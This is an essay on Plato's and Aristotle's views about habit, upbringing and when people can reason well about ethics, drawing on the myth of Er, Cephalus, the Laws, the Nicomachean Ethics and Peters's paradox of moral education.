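This seems the right way to think about the age limit, but it is hard to apply. Most of the people who must judge whether a society raises its young well grew up in it, and those with the worst upbringing may be the most satisfied with it. A young person's family may also be much better or worse than the surrounding society. And as Heckel notes, nobody outside Callipolis can keep the young away from arguments. Adults are therefore choosing whether to help them with arguments they will meet anyway.

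Heckel finds one kind of help in Plato's *Laws*. A young man believes the gods do not care about human beings, because he sees wicked people prosper. The Athenian who leads the conversation refutes him by arguing that such neglect would be incompatible with the gods' goodness, knowledge and power, then tells a myth in which every soul ends up in the place it deserves. Refutation unsettles this young man as it unsettled the adopted son, but the Athenian stays to steady him. Heckel admits that the myth works rather as flattery does, by strengthening one part of the soul. It may bring the young man back to decent beliefs, but it does not teach him to deal with the next contradiction himself.

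Rogers's remedy is more useful for that. He wants philosophy students to start an assignment by putting forward a position of their own, even if it rests on a misreading. They would then work out its consequences and try to refute it, with the tutor correcting them as they go. Students may still lose some of the beliefs they grew up with, but they also get practice in building new ones. We would need studies of actual classrooms to know whether such practice works for children.

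## Is a good habit without philosophy enough?

Philosophical argument can unsettle people who meet it too early, so a well-raised person might do better never to take it up. He could keep his promises and pay his debts all his life without asking why he should. This would be virtue by habit alone, or steady good conduct that rests on custom and training without an understanding of why it is good. Many admirable people seem to have no other kind of virtue. Plato gives a decent argument for being content with it and several reasons to worry about it.

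### The road to Larissa

The argument comes from the *Meno*, Plato's dialogue about whether anyone can teach virtue. Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to Larissa and guides others there. A man who has never made the journey, but has a true belief about the road, would guide them just as well. Meno suggests that true belief will succeed only some of the time, but Socrates replies that it will succeed as long as the man holds it. He concludes that true belief is as good a guide to acting rightly as knowledge is.

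Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more than true belief. Socrates compares true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. True beliefs do only good while they stay, but they soon escape from the mind unless a person ties them down by working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and last.

Suppose a girl correctly believes that she should not read her sister's letters. By this argument, she acts as well today as a philosopher would. If she also understood why the letters are private, she would be less likely to drop the belief when a friend told her that everyone reads letters, or when she badly wanted to read one.

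However, the guardians' convictions in the *Republic* are supposed to last like a good dye, long before any study of dialectic. If the dye holds, they may not need the tie. But Plato does not seem satisfied with this. As Giasoumi (2025), in *The Myth of Er in Plato's Republic*, points out, Socrates also likens people who have true beliefs without understanding to the blind, who may take the right road without seeing it. (Aristotle later uses a similar image for natural virtue.)

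The example of Larissa also makes true belief look more useful than it is, because the man's belief is about the exact road he has to take. Upbringing mostly supplies general rules. A traveller who has memorised directions does as well as a guide until a flood carries away the bridge. Then he is stuck, even though he remembers the directions perfectly. The man with his mad friend's weapon is in the same position.

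### Cephalus goes to his sacrifice

Cephalus is Plato's best portrait of a man who gets by without philosophy. He says his pleasure in conversation has grown as his bodily pleasures have faded. Stories about punishment in Hades used to make him laugh and now frighten him, so he values his money mainly because it saves a decent man from dying in debt to a god or a human being. When Socrates asks whether it is right to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad, Cephalus hands the argument to his son and goes off, laughing, to see to his sacrifice. He does not come back, although the conversation lasts for many hours, as Rout (2025) observes in *The Role of Cephalus in Plato's Republic*.

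Cephalus had a good record. His son Lysias, a famous orator, said in a speech that Cephalus lived in Athens for thirty years without ever appearing in court as prosecutor or defendant. Lysias was trying to convict a man over the death of Lysias's brother and had good reason to praise the family, but Rout thinks he is unlikely to have lied about this.

Scholars disagree about what kind of man Plato's Cephalus is. Some think he has absorbed his society's standards and wants to follow them, while others think he began to care about justice only when he started to fear death. DiRado's *Cephalus, the Myth of Er, and Remaining Virtuous in Unvirtuous Times* leaves the question open because on either view Cephalus takes his standards from convention and sees no need to examine them.

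Scholars disagree about whether Cephalus was wrong to leave the discussion. C. D. C. Reeve thinks that Cephalus is already good and is therefore the wrong person to cross-examine. John Beversluis says that a man can be better at being just than at explaining justice, and that failing to explain it is no disgrace. DiRado replies that Cephalus himself wants to go back over his life and count up his injustices. Someone with mistaken standards of justice may leave debts unpaid without knowing it, just as a trader who cannot do arithmetic will not keep accurate books, however honest he is.

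This is a fair reply, but it proves less than DiRado wants. Cephalus sees at once that nobody should give the weapon back, and DiRado admits that Cephalus moves easily between what a trader owes a customer and what one friend owes another. Most of us can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and Cephalus may judge justice in much the same way. His habits would fail him only if his customs conflicted and he had no sense of which to follow, and Plato does not show him in that situation.

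### The first soul to choose

Plato does show another man in difficulty in the myth of Er, which ends the *Republic*. Er, a soldier, dies in battle, comes back to life and reports what he saw in the afterlife. Judges send just souls to heaven for a thousand years of rewards and unjust ones below the earth for a thousand years of punishment. The souls then meet to choose their next lives, in an order set by lot. A spokesman for the goddess Lachesis warns them to choose carefully, since even the last to choose can find an acceptable life, and anyone who chooses badly is to blame for it.

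The soul that chooses first immediately takes the greatest tyranny, out of folly and greed, without noticing that this life includes eating his own children. When he finds out, he blames chance, the gods and everything except himself. He had come down from heaven, and had spent his last life in an orderly city, "participating in virtue by habit, without philosophy", as Allan Bloom translates it.

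Socrates says that souls from heaven often made this mistake because hardship had not trained them. Most of those from below had suffered and had seen others suffer, so they did not rush their choice. Rout takes him to mean that most of the souls who chose badly had been just, and rightly points out that it would not follow that most just souls chose badly. But Socrates adds that most souls exchanged a good life for a bad one or the reverse, so the mistake can hardly have been rare.

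DiRado thinks the afterlife stands for any situation in which a person can no longer rely on his city's guidance, such as emigration, a revolution or a problem nobody has faced before. Someone who is good by convention depends on others' praise and blame to maintain his standards. Without them, he adopts new standards or gives in to desires that the old ones restrained. But he stays confident because his first impressions have always won him approval, so he decides quickly and may do worse than a moderately unjust person whom punishment has taught to hesitate.

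DiRado's historical example is the Thirty, the oligarchs who took power in Athens in 404 BCE. They killed Cephalus's son Polemarchus and seized the family's property. In Plato's *Apology*, they order Socrates and four other men to fetch Leon of Salamis to be executed. Socrates goes home, and the other four fetch Leon. DiRado suspects that many people who obeyed such orders had behaved justly under the democracy and kept doing as they were told.

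The example does not fit the myth very well. The souls in heaven had a thousand years to lose their good habits, whereas the Thirty ruled for about eight months. Leon's captors may just have been afraid, and Plato does not say how they had behaved before. Habit can also make people harder to corrupt. A man who refuses to inform on his neighbours because nobody in his family would do such a thing may hold out longer than a cleverer man who can think of reasons to cooperate.

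DiRado's point about complacency is more convincing. People who have always been praised for their conduct have had little reason to examine it, so they could do great harm if they suddenly gained power. Keum, in *Plato's Myth of Er and the Reconfiguration of Nature*, reads the choice of lives as a further test of whether a soul has absorbed its philosophical education, like the tests used to select the ideal city's rulers. The test is hard because nobody is there to approve or disapprove until the soul has chosen.

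Giasoumi explains the first soul's failure using the list in Book 3 of the *Republic* of ways to lose a true belief. Pain cannot have forced the belief out of him, since he had been in heaven. Probably nobody talked him out of it either, because the souls had just heard how the tyrant Ardiaeus suffers for his crimes. Giasoumi concludes that the first soul forgot what a good life was and was then dazzled by wealth and pleasure. Socrates predicts something similar in the *Meno* for a belief that nobody has tied down.

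Rout compares the first soul with Cephalus, since both are just by convention, neither cares for philosophy, and Cephalus trusts in his money. Giasoumi thinks the soul is more like Glaucon, the young man listening to the story, whose brother Adeimantus likens him to the honour-loving man for his love of victory. Neither comparison is exact. Socrates blames the soul's greed and folly and does not mention a love of victory. Cephalus is relieved that old age has freed him from lust, and seems unlikely to snatch at a tyranny. But as DiRado notes, he owes this relief to his age, not to his own efforts. If he were young again, as a soul starting a new life would be, he would have to control the same desires with the same unexamined habits.

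Giasoumi also answers an objection by Francisco Gonzalez, who argues that the myth undermines its own praise of philosophy because many souls choose well only because they have suffered. The soul of Odysseus, for example, chooses last, remembers its old troubles, and searches for a long time until it finds the quiet life of a private citizen, which everyone else has ignored. Giasoumi replies that souls like these choose lives that are good only in comparison with bad ones. If they live these lives well by habit, they will go to heaven, grow careless and risk choosing badly again. This reply explains why suffering is not a permanent cure, but it also implies that philosophy is not the only thing that teaches people to choose carefully.

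It is also unclear how much philosophy Socrates demands. He tells Glaucon that each of us should put aside other studies and learn to tell a good life from a bad one. Yet he wants a person to carry into the afterlife an unbreakable *belief* that the better life is the one that makes the soul more just. Giasoumi argues that only knowledge could make a belief unbreakable. That would fit the *Meno*, but Socrates does not say so here, and the guardians' dyed beliefs were also supposed to be very nearly unbreakable.

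### Preludes, travellers and a council

In the myth, Plato warns individuals about relying on habit, but he does not discuss how a city should respond. He takes this up in the *Laws*, a late dialogue in which an unnamed Athenian, the Cretan Cleinias and the Spartan Megillus discuss legislation and then plan a Cretan colony called Magnesia.

Early in Plato's *Laws*, the Athenian tells his Cretan and Spartan companions that if their cities' laws are reasonably good, one of the best must be the law that forbids the young to ask which laws are right or wrong. Everyone must agree that the laws are good because they came from the gods. An old man who notices a defect may mention it to a ruler or to someone his own age, provided that no young man is present. This exception suits the Athenian, who wants to criticise their laws, because all three speakers are old.

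Magnesia's citizens get more explanation than this rule might suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) describes their early education as shaping feelings before understanding, much as in the *Republic*. But the Athenian also wants the lawgiver to put persuasive preludes before the laws. He compares a law that only threatens to the orders a slave doctor gives slaves without explanation. A free doctor, by contrast, looks into the illness with his free patient, teaches him about it as far as possible, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded him.

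His first example is a marriage law. The bare law requires a man to marry between thirty and thirty-five or pay a fine. The prelude adds a reason, which is that human beings naturally desire immortality and share in it by leaving children and grandchildren behind. The reason is not very good, but a young man could think about whether it applied to him.

Scholars disagree about how far the preludes appeal to reason. Christopher Bobonich thinks they are meant to help citizens understand, while others stress their appeals to shame, honour and fear of the gods. Later in the dialogue, the Athenian imagines a slave doctor laughing at a free doctor for practically turning his patients into doctors. He accepts the comparison and says that he and his friends are educating the citizens rather than legislating. But the education goes mostly one way. The free doctor learns from what his patient tells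 him, whereas a citizen cannot ask a written prelude questions, and the lawgiver makes the poets teach the same doctrines.

In the twelfth book of Plato's *Laws*, the Athenian says that habit is not enough. In R. G. Bury's translation, hosted by Perseids, a state cannot safeguard its laws unless it grasps them "not by habit only, but also by conviction". In Benjamin Jowett's, citizens need "an intelligent understanding" of them. The difference matters because a fanatic can have conviction without understanding. The Greek word, *gnōmē*, can mean judgement, and Jowett's "understanding" fits better with the inquiry that follows. But Bury is right that the sentence is about the state, so it does not say that every citizen must understand the laws.

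The Athenian therefore gives the work to a few people. Nobody under forty may go abroad except to fight, and nobody of any age may go on private business. Selected observers, aged between fifty and sixty, travel in search of wise people, who are found in badly governed cities as often as in good ones. The observers are to confirm the laws that are sound and help correct those that are not. The Athenian thus concedes that a well-governed city can learn from someone raised in a worse one.

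Observers report to a council that meets every day between dawn and sunrise. Its members include the ten oldest guardians of the laws, priests who have won awards for virtue, and current and former heads of education. Each member brings a companion aged thirty to forty. When Plato returns to the council later in the book, observers must pass an examination before joining. The Athenian compares the younger men to the city's eyes and the older ones to its mind. But the younger men study whatever their elders approve, so they have little chance to pursue an idea that the elders dislike. An observer who comes back corrupted must keep away from everyone, and if a court convicts him of meddling with education or the laws, the penalty is death.

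### Examination by a few or by everyone

One could conclude from this that most people should stay with habit while a few examine it for them. The *Laws* supports this view fairly well. The Athenian excuses the mass of citizens for merely following the laws, but will not accept a guardian who has not studied every available proof about the gods. He is talking about religion here, but he has just said that guardians must know and be able to explain the truth about all good things.

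This arrangement has advantages. A farmer can keep his true beliefs without working out the reasons for them himself, because the council maintains the laws and schools that preserve them. He also doesn't risk losing his convictions in arguments he can't handle. Similarly, most of us take medicine without being able to say how it works.

But the first soul in the myth is a difficult case for this view. He came from the kind of orderly city that should have protected him, and he made his disastrous choice after he left it. A council can examine laws on a farmer's behalf, but it cannot help him if he emigrates or if the Thirty take it over. Its mistakes also become everyone's mistakes, and citizens who know only that they should obey will be slow to notice them.

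The alternative is that everyone needs some examination. Socrates says that "each of us" should study how to tell good lives from bad ones, and the preludes are addressed to all the citizens. It is hard to say how much examination is enough, but if everyone had to complete Plato's course in dialectic, almost nobody would be safe. DiRado suggests that people who cannot master dialectic may still benefit from a true account of why justice is good, and that even someone who learns only that he is ignorant may slow down before a difficult decision. He concedes that this is in tension with Socrates' warnings about refuting the young.

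The two views are easier to combine than they look, because revising a city's laws is different from applying them to one's own life. Few people need to revise laws, and it makes sense to leave that to those with the time and ability, but nobody can entirely avoid applying them. The man with the weapon might reasonably ask a wiser neighbour what to do, if one is available, instead of working out the answer himself. But he will ask only if he notices that this is not an ordinary case of returning what he owes, and for that he needs at least a rough idea of why people should return things.

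## What does Aristotle require before a person can reason well about ethics?

Aristotle (384–322 BCE) spent about twenty years in Plato's school, and he agreed with Plato that people need the right feelings before arguments about ethics can do them much good. He credits Plato with the point that we should learn from childhood to enjoy and dislike the right things. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, judging well takes good habits, a lot of experience and practical wisdom. A person can have all of these without being a philosopher, and Aristotle does not add Plato's requirements of five years of dialectic and a vision of the good.

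### Who should come to the lectures

In the first book, Aristotle says that a young person is not a suitable listener for lectures on political science, which for him includes ethics. The lectures start from the actions that make up a life and are about them, and the young have little experience of those actions. The young also tend to follow their feelings, and lectures that aim at better action are of no use to someone who will act on his feelings anyway.

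Experience matters partly because Aristotle thinks that conclusions in ethics hold only for the most part. Even good things often do harm, he says, and some people have been ruined by their wealth or their courage. A boy of fifteen can say that courage is good, but if he has never known anyone whose courage did more harm than good, he has little idea when the generalisation fails. He may treat it as a rule without exceptions, or drop it at the first counterexample.

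Aristotle thinks people can be led by their feelings at any age, so a man of fifty without self-control gets no more from lectures on ethics than a boy does. Later he compares people who discuss virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctors but follow none of their advice.

Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that experience (*empeiria*) and good habits are separate requirements, whereas other scholars tend to treat experience as part of a good upbringing. Jimenez points out that Aristotle introduces the remark about feelings with a phrase meaning "and further", which he typically uses to raise a new point. Time also affects the two differently, because all young people lack experience and gain it by living longer, but living longer does not by itself teach anyone self-control.

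### "The that" and "the because"

A little later in the first book, Aristotle explains why the listener needs good habits. Every inquiry needs a starting point, and in ethics it is "the that", which means knowing that something is so. "The because" means understanding why. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good*, follows the ancient commentators in taking "the that" to be knowledge of which actions are fine or just. "Fine" translates *kalon*, often rendered "noble", and describes actions that are admirable and worth doing for their own sake.

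A girl who knows that reading her sister's letters would be shabby has "the that". If she can also explain what privacy does for people who live together, and why a good life needs it, she has "the because" too.

Burnyeat stresses that Aristotle does not think neat rules can capture what is fine or just, so to have "the that", a learner mainly needs to know that particular actions were right in particular circumstances. From many such cases the learner picks up a general attitude that no rule fully expresses. With such a feel for fair dealing, the man holding his mad friend's weapon may see that he should keep it, even before he can say why.

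Aristotle adds that someone to whom "the that" (what is so) is plain enough will not need "the because" (why it is so) as well. He seems to mean that a person can begin without knowing the reasons. He can hardly mean that reasons never matter, since he goes on to discuss them for ten books.

To teach "the because", Aristotle sorts and explains moral experiences that his listeners already have, which deepens their understanding of them. Sanderse (2018), in *Does Aristotle Believe That Habituation Is Only for Children?*, reports Iakovos Vasiliou's view that "the because" does not include a proof, from outside ethics, that people should care about virtue. Thrasymachus, who thinks that justice is for fools, would therefore get little from the course.

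For people who have neither "the that" nor any way of getting it, Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who says that the best man understands everything for himself, that a man who listens to good advice is good too, and that a man who neither understands for himself nor takes to heart what others tell him is useless. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle means this seriously, and that the best man is the one who has "the because" and can work out what to do in varied circumstances, while the man who takes good advice to heart can profit from the lectures.

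Hesiod ranks judging for oneself first and listening to good advice a respectable second, so he thinks better of deference than many modern philosophers do. Aristotle treats listening to good advice as a stage on the way to judging for oneself. However, Hesiod praises listening only to *good* advice, and his verses would not help a boy raised among thieves find out that he is listening to the wrong people.

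### Acting as a good person acts

A person can do the right thing by following good advice, but in the second book of the Nicomachean Ethics Aristotle says that this is not enough to act virtuously. The person must also know what he is doing, choose the action for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

Suppose three boys each return a lost purse. The first gives it to the owner by accident, mistaking her for someone else. The second returns it for the reward. The third returns it because it is hers, but he is in a good mood, and last week he kept one. All three did what a just person would do, but not in the way a just person would do it. A boy meets all of Aristotle's conditions only if he knows whose purse it is, returns it because that is the just thing to do, and would do the same when short of money.

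Aristotle says that knowledge matters little for being good compared with choice and character, which come from repeatedly doing just acts. He therefore sets a higher standard for being good than for attending lectures on ethics. A listener needs good habits and some experience, but may still be some way from acting with full virtue.

### Why young mathematicians lack practical wisdom

Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the settled ability to see and choose what is right in particular circumstances. In the sixth book, Aristotle notes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but that nobody thinks a young person has practical wisdom. Mathematics deals with abstractions, which the young can grasp without much experience. Practical wisdom concerns particular things as well as general ones, and people get to know particulars only through experience, which takes time. Aristotle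 says that when a subject depends on experience, the young can repeat its principles without being convinced of them.

Aristotle uses diet to illustrate why ethical reasoning requires knowledge of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, and will do worse than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Similarly, a student may know that one should be tactful with the bereaved but not whether a joke would help a particular widower. An aunt who has been to many funerals probably knows, even if she has never studied ethics.

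Good impulses do not make up for the lack. Later in the sixth book, Aristotle says that children and animals can have good natural dispositions, but that these do harm without understanding, just as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily. A naturally generous boy might give the family's rent to the first beggar he meets. A meaner boy would do less damage, as a weaker body falls less hard. Aristotle concludes that nobody is fully good without practical wisdom, and also that nobody has practical wisdom without being good. This looks circular, but it need not be if the two grow together. (How habit can produce someone who reasons at all is a further puzzle.)

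Aristotle infers that we should listen to the undemonstrated sayings of experienced and older people no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given them "an eye to see aright", in Jimenez's translation. Jimenez points out that Aristotle includes old and experienced people in general, as well as those with practical wisdom. The aunt may be right about the joke even if she cannot say why, and a nephew would be wrong to ignore her until she gave an argument.

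But people with bad aims can also have experience, and Jimenez's best evidence that experience differs from good habits is Aristotle's discussion of soldiers. Professional soldiers look braver than anyone because they know how to use their weapons and have seen enough false alarms to stay calm when others panic. Yet when the enemy outnumbers them, they are the first to run, because they fear death more than disgrace. Citizen soldiers, who have less experience but a better sense of what is shameful, die at their posts, as Aristotle says they did in a battle at the temple of Hermes. The professionals learned from experience how to fight and when a danger was real, but not what was worth dying for.

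Aristotle advises listening to the old, but a young person needs fairly good habits already to judge which of their advice to take. An old swindler has plenty of experience and may give excellent advice on how to handle a nervous customer. Without those habits, the young person would not see that he should reject the swindler's advice on whether to cheat the customer.

### Pleasure, pain or shame?

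If reasoning about ethics starts from "the that", how a learner acquires it is important. Aristotle says that some starting points come by habituation, but he does not explain in detail how repeated action could teach anyone that an action is fine.

Burnyeat thinks Aristotle requires a person to take pleasure in fine actions. Adults tell a child that sharing is just, and guide him so that he shares. By sharing, he discovers that it is enjoyable in itself, and so that what they told him is true. He can then say "I have learned that it is just to share", and mean more by it than a child who has only heard it said. He does not yet know why it is true, but the judgement is now his own. On this account, a young person can begin to judge for himself once he enjoys fine actions because they are fine. This may happen at different ages for different virtues, since many children enjoy sharing long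 before they enjoy owning up.

The philosopher Howard Curzer objects that learners mostly do not enjoy acting well. Standing one's ground is unpleasant for anyone too fearful, and refusing a third helping is unpleasant for anyone too greedy. Even good people often find doing the right thing painful, as Aristotle admits about courage. Curzer thinks people learn through pain. They first avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, and gradually come to punish themselves. They then learn which acts are wrong by feeling shame, and regret leads them to act better and finally to feel better. Only then does anyone teach them why good acts are good. Curzer admits that this sequence is somewhat speculative.

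If Curzer is right, a person comes to understand why acts are right or wrong only after he has learned to act and feel as he should, and he must wait until then to judge for himself. He may know which acts are wrong long before that. For example, a young man who regrets every lie but keeps lying already knows that lying is wrong.

A weaker form of Burnyeat's account can survive the objection. In a passage that Burnyeat quotes, Aristotle says that the brave man stands his ground and delights in this "or at least is not pained". The learner might need only enough satisfaction in having acted well to see that the action was worth the trouble. Broadie (1991), in *Ethics with Aristotle*, suggests that doing things one does not feel like doing may be the only way to learn from scratch that some things are worth doing even though they are not immediately pleasant. At the start of the tenth book,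 Aristotle says that we steer the young by both pleasure and pain, so a theory of upbringing does not seem to have to choose between them.

In *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2020), Jimenez gives shame the main role in turning a learner who does as he is told into someone who chooses fine actions for their own sake. She argues that learners must care a little about what is fine from the start, because if they acted only for rewards or to avoid punishment, it would be a mystery how they ever came to care about anything else. Shame builds on this early concern, because a person who feels shame wants to deserve respect as well as get it, and attends to what his actions reveal about his character.

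Critics have attacked both parts of this view. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Jimenez's book points out that, for Aristotle, nature enables us to acquire virtues but does not give us a head start. Hampson, in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, denies that learners must act from virtuous motives to become virtuous. Singpurwalla (2022), reviewing the same book, agrees that children have some early sense of what is fine but thinks it belongs to reason. In her account, a girl first wants praise, then wants to deserve it, and so has to think about what is really praiseworthy. Eventually she acts well whether or not anyone approves.

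Shame also seems a poor preparation for independence, since it makes people care what others think. Jimenez replies that the well-brought-up learner cares only about the opinions of decent people, and decides for himself who they are. The *Notre Dame* reviewer answers that someone who makes only this one choice is unlikely to become very independent. This seems right, but the choice is a useful start. A fourteen-year-old who stops minding what the school bully thinks of her, but still minds what her grandmother thinks, has made a moral judgement of her own.

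On Jimenez's account, people begin to judge early but need help to do it well until they have years of experience. It is hard to be more exact. The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2021) objects that her learners are sometimes boys, sometimes people of at least seventeen or eighteen who can already deliberate, and sometimes men old enough to fight. Aristotle does offer one sign of progress. He praises shame in the young but not in older people, who should not be doing anything shameful. A person who behaves well without needing other people's disapproval is probably ready to judge a good deal for himself.

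### The boy raised among thieves, at forty

Aristotle's requirements are encouraging for people with good parents, but a boy who grew up among thieves got the wrong habits through no fault of his own. Suppose he is now forty, thoughtful and widely read, and has begun to wonder whether he should go on stealing. He has plenty of experience, but Aristotle seems to exclude him from the discussion he needs because of his bad habits.

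In the tenth book, Aristotle says that argument cannot, or at least cannot easily, change what people have long absorbed by habit. Someone who lives by his feelings would not listen to an argument against them, or understand it if he did. In *Formation Fast and Slow*, Kristjánsson (2024) concludes that Aristotle gives badly raised people no second chance, and calls this a dispiriting determinism.

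That may be too harsh. "Not easy" does not mean impossible, and Wivestad (2023) quotes Aristotle's remark that habit, though hard to change, is easier to change than nature. Aristotle also distinguishes the self-indulgent man, who has no regrets and whom he thinks incurable, from the weak-willed man, who regrets what he does and can improve. A thief who lies awake thinking about a widow he robbed is more like the weak-willed man. He already has part of "the that", since he sees that robbing her was wrong. He may have got it from the thieves. In the *Republic*, Socrates observes that even a gang of robbers would achieve nothing if its members wronged one another, so the boy probably learned to divide the takings fairly. He now has to see that the widow has a claim to fair treatment too.

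Seeing this will not stop him from wanting to steal. He needs new habits for that. Sanderse argues against several philosophers who treat habituation mainly as a method for children. Aristotle says in the tenth book that adults must practise what they learned when young and confirm it by habit, and that the city needs laws for them too. Sanderse understands habituation as a series of attempts to act well, in which a person thinks about what went wrong and adjusts the next attempt. An adult can do this, and a reflective adult may do it better than a child.

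Sanderse applies the remarks about practice only to adults who had a good upbringing and want to keep or improve what it gave them. For people who do not care about virtue, Aristotle relies on law. They behave decently because they fear punishment, and Sanderse thinks they can gradually internalise other people's judgements until they hold back even when nobody would catch them. People in between need both outside control and their own efforts, and the thief at forty seems to be one of them. He can reform this way, but obedience will teach him nothing useful if the city's laws are bad or its magistrates take a share of stolen goods.

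In *Undoing Bad Upbringing through Contemplation* (2014), Kristjánsson proposes contemplation as a faster way to undo the effects of a bad upbringing, though he grants that this goes beyond what Aristotle wrote. According to Sanderse, Kristjánsson also admits that the method is elitist because it requires high intelligence. Our thief is well read, so the method might suit him, but it would not help most of the people he grew up with.

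In the later essay, Kristjánsson distinguishes two routes that Aristotle allows. Children with good models learn to act well and enjoy it, and from late adolescence they begin to examine the traits they grew up with. Children from chaotic homes who have some decent models may learn to control themselves, but they have to force themselves to be good, which Kristjánsson compares to eating their greens without enjoying them. For those who had no good models, he turns to Plato and the possibility of an epiphany, a sudden and moving experience that changes someone's outlook for the better. He thinks a teacher can sometimes help bring one about, perhaps through great physical hardship or time in the wilderness, but concedes that nobody can really plan one and that it may do harm.

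Some people do change suddenly, but an epiphany does not give a thief the habits he needs the next time he passes an open window with a purse on the sill. He will have to walk past many such windows before it becomes easy. Kristjánsson's methods might give him a reason to start, but most of the change would then have to come from the practice that Sanderse describes.

In the meantime, the thief can at least avoid being Hesiod's useless man by taking advice. He knows that his feelings about other people's property are unreliable, something many better-raised people never have to learn about their own feelings, so he has good reason to ask someone decent before he acts. He may find it hard to choose the right person because thieves taught him whom to respect.

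## How can training by habit produce someone who reasons?

Aristotle thinks good habits prepare people to reason about ethics, but he says little about how they do this. The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters made this puzzle famous in a paper he delivered in 1963. Young children cannot yet grasp a rational moral code, he said, so they must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". But a person acting from habit does not stop to work out what to do, so years of acting this way seem like poor preparation for reasoning. Peters called this the paradox of moral education.

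Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection* that there is no logical contradiction in a well-trained child growing up to reason. The difficulty is to explain how it happens.

Suppose two parents teach their daughter to tell the truth. They praise her when she owns up and send her to her room when she lies, and by six she rarely lies. At thirteen she hears that some older boys plan to beat up a friend and will ask her tomorrow where to find him. She wonders whether to lie. It is hard to see how being trained to give true answers taught her to question whether she should give one.

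Her case contains three puzzles. The psychological puzzle is how a girl who learned to tell the truth automatically comes to ask whether she should. The moral puzzle is what entitled her parents to shape her before she could agree to it. The ownership puzzle is how her honesty can be her own if her parents put it there. *Aristotle, Emotions, and Education* (Kristjánsson, 2007) separates the psychological puzzle from the moral one and treats ownership as part of the moral one, but it helps to keep all three apart. If scientists invented a pill that turned obedient children into thoughtful adults, we would know how the change happens, but not whether parents may give a child the pill or whether her opinions afterwards would be hers.

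### Habits that adapt

*R.S. Peters' comprehensive theory of moral education* (Cuypers, 2014) sets out Peters' good reasons for thinking that children need habits. A child who tells the truth only to avoid a scolding does not yet treat truth-telling as a rule, and she has to accept that a rule has authority before she can ask whether it deserves any. A principle such as "consider everyone's interests" also means little to a child who has never shared a toy or kept a promise, because she has nothing to apply it to. Adults need habits too, since having to reason out every action from the beginning would soon exhaust them.

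Peters's solution depends on distinguishing habits that close the mind from habits that can adapt. On his account, a habit is a settled tendency to repeat an action, more or less automatically, in routine situations, but a person can review the habit and decide against it when the routine breaks down. The girl's habit can adapt if she notices that the boys' question is different from her mother asking who broke a plate. It has closed her mind if she would answer the boys before noticing any difference, or if she is too frightened of lying to think about it.

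This shows that habit and reason are compatible, but it doesn't explain what makes a habit adaptable. Peters believed that only reward and punishment, or praise and blame, could implant moral rules in young children. As Cuypers explains, Peters also saw that habits formed this way give no guidance in unfamiliar situations and may lapse when the rewards stop. Children must also come to understand principles and care about other people, and habit alone does not explain how they do either.

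Peters's metaphor may be part of the trouble. According to *On R. S. Peters' "reason and habit"* (2021), he took it from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who was contrasting vocational training with university education and did not mean that one comes before the other. Peters, however, put habit before reason. If the two start together, the gap to explain is much smaller.

### When does reasoning start?

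Scholars of Aristotle disagree about whether they do start together. Curzer, who thinks explanations come last, takes Aristotle's habituation to be mechanical. Nancy Sherman argues that if it were, the change from child to mature adult would be a mystery. In her view children use judgement from the beginning, because to practise anything properly they have to notice their mistakes and follow advice. (Burnyeat's reading falls between these, with a mindless stage followed by a more thoughtful one.)

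Kristjánsson sides partly with each of them. He agrees with Sherman that training sharpens perception, since a child who learns that one act is shameful must learn to recognise others like it. But a craftsman can develop a sharper eye without asking what his product is for, and a parent who says "Don't do that, you'll hurt your sister" gives a reason of sorts without leading the child to ask why hurting people matters. Kristjánsson thinks critical reason develops only when verbal instruction about the good life is added to good habits. He says we know that the two combine, just as we know that novices pushed onto the ice eventually learn to skate, but he leaves it to psychologists to explain how.

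Some philosophers would say that training by habit needs nothing added to it. John McDowell reads Aristotle as holding that a good upbringing teaches people to see what is worth doing, and that afterwards they only get better at seeing it. On this reading, there is no gap between habit and reason. Kristjánsson objects that this leaves people no way to judge whether the culture they grew up in was any good. The objection is fair, but his own answer makes little progress beyond Peters on the psychological puzzle. He says that most people learn to reason for themselves but doesn't explain why some do not.

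Cochran (2020), in *Aristotle's Notion of Teaching and Its Role in His Theory*, argues that the puzzle rests on a misreading, because Aristotle relies mostly on teaching, not habituation, to produce practical wisdom. Cochran thinks that teaching, for Aristotle, means giving students a true account of a subject that goes back to its basic principles. Habituation trains the feelings and teaching trains the intellect, so even quite mechanical habits would not stop someone from learning to reason, just as playing scales does not stop a pianist from studying harmony.

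This removes the apparent contradiction, but Cochran sets a high standard for teaching. He compares the practically wise person to a doctor who uses her knowledge of medicine to decide how to treat a particular patient. A thirteen-year-old has probably had no comparable course on the human good, yet she is already wondering about the lie. Something must have prepared her for this before anyone taught her ethics in Cochran's sense.

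Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, thinks that forming a habit itself prepares a child to reason. Her example is learning to say "please" and "thank you". Adults first say the words themselves, then correct the child when she leaves them out. Later they only ask "What do you say?", and later still they may just raise an eyebrow or wait. They never give her an argument, but when an adult only raises an eyebrow, she has to work out what was missing from what she said and correct it herself. Honesty can be taught the same way. If the girl once told her father that the dog had eaten the biscuits, he may have simply waited until she tried again.

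Vigani also draws on research about sport. Expert cricket batters can tell roughly where the ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand, because they have learned which of his movements to watch. Baseball players at Duke University practise a similar skill in virtual reality by calling each pitch a ball or a strike. As they make correct calls, the simulation cuts pitches off earlier, so they have to pick up the signs sooner. If moral training also builds habits of attention, a girl who has often had to notice whom a lie would hurt may notice just as quickly whom the truth would hurt.

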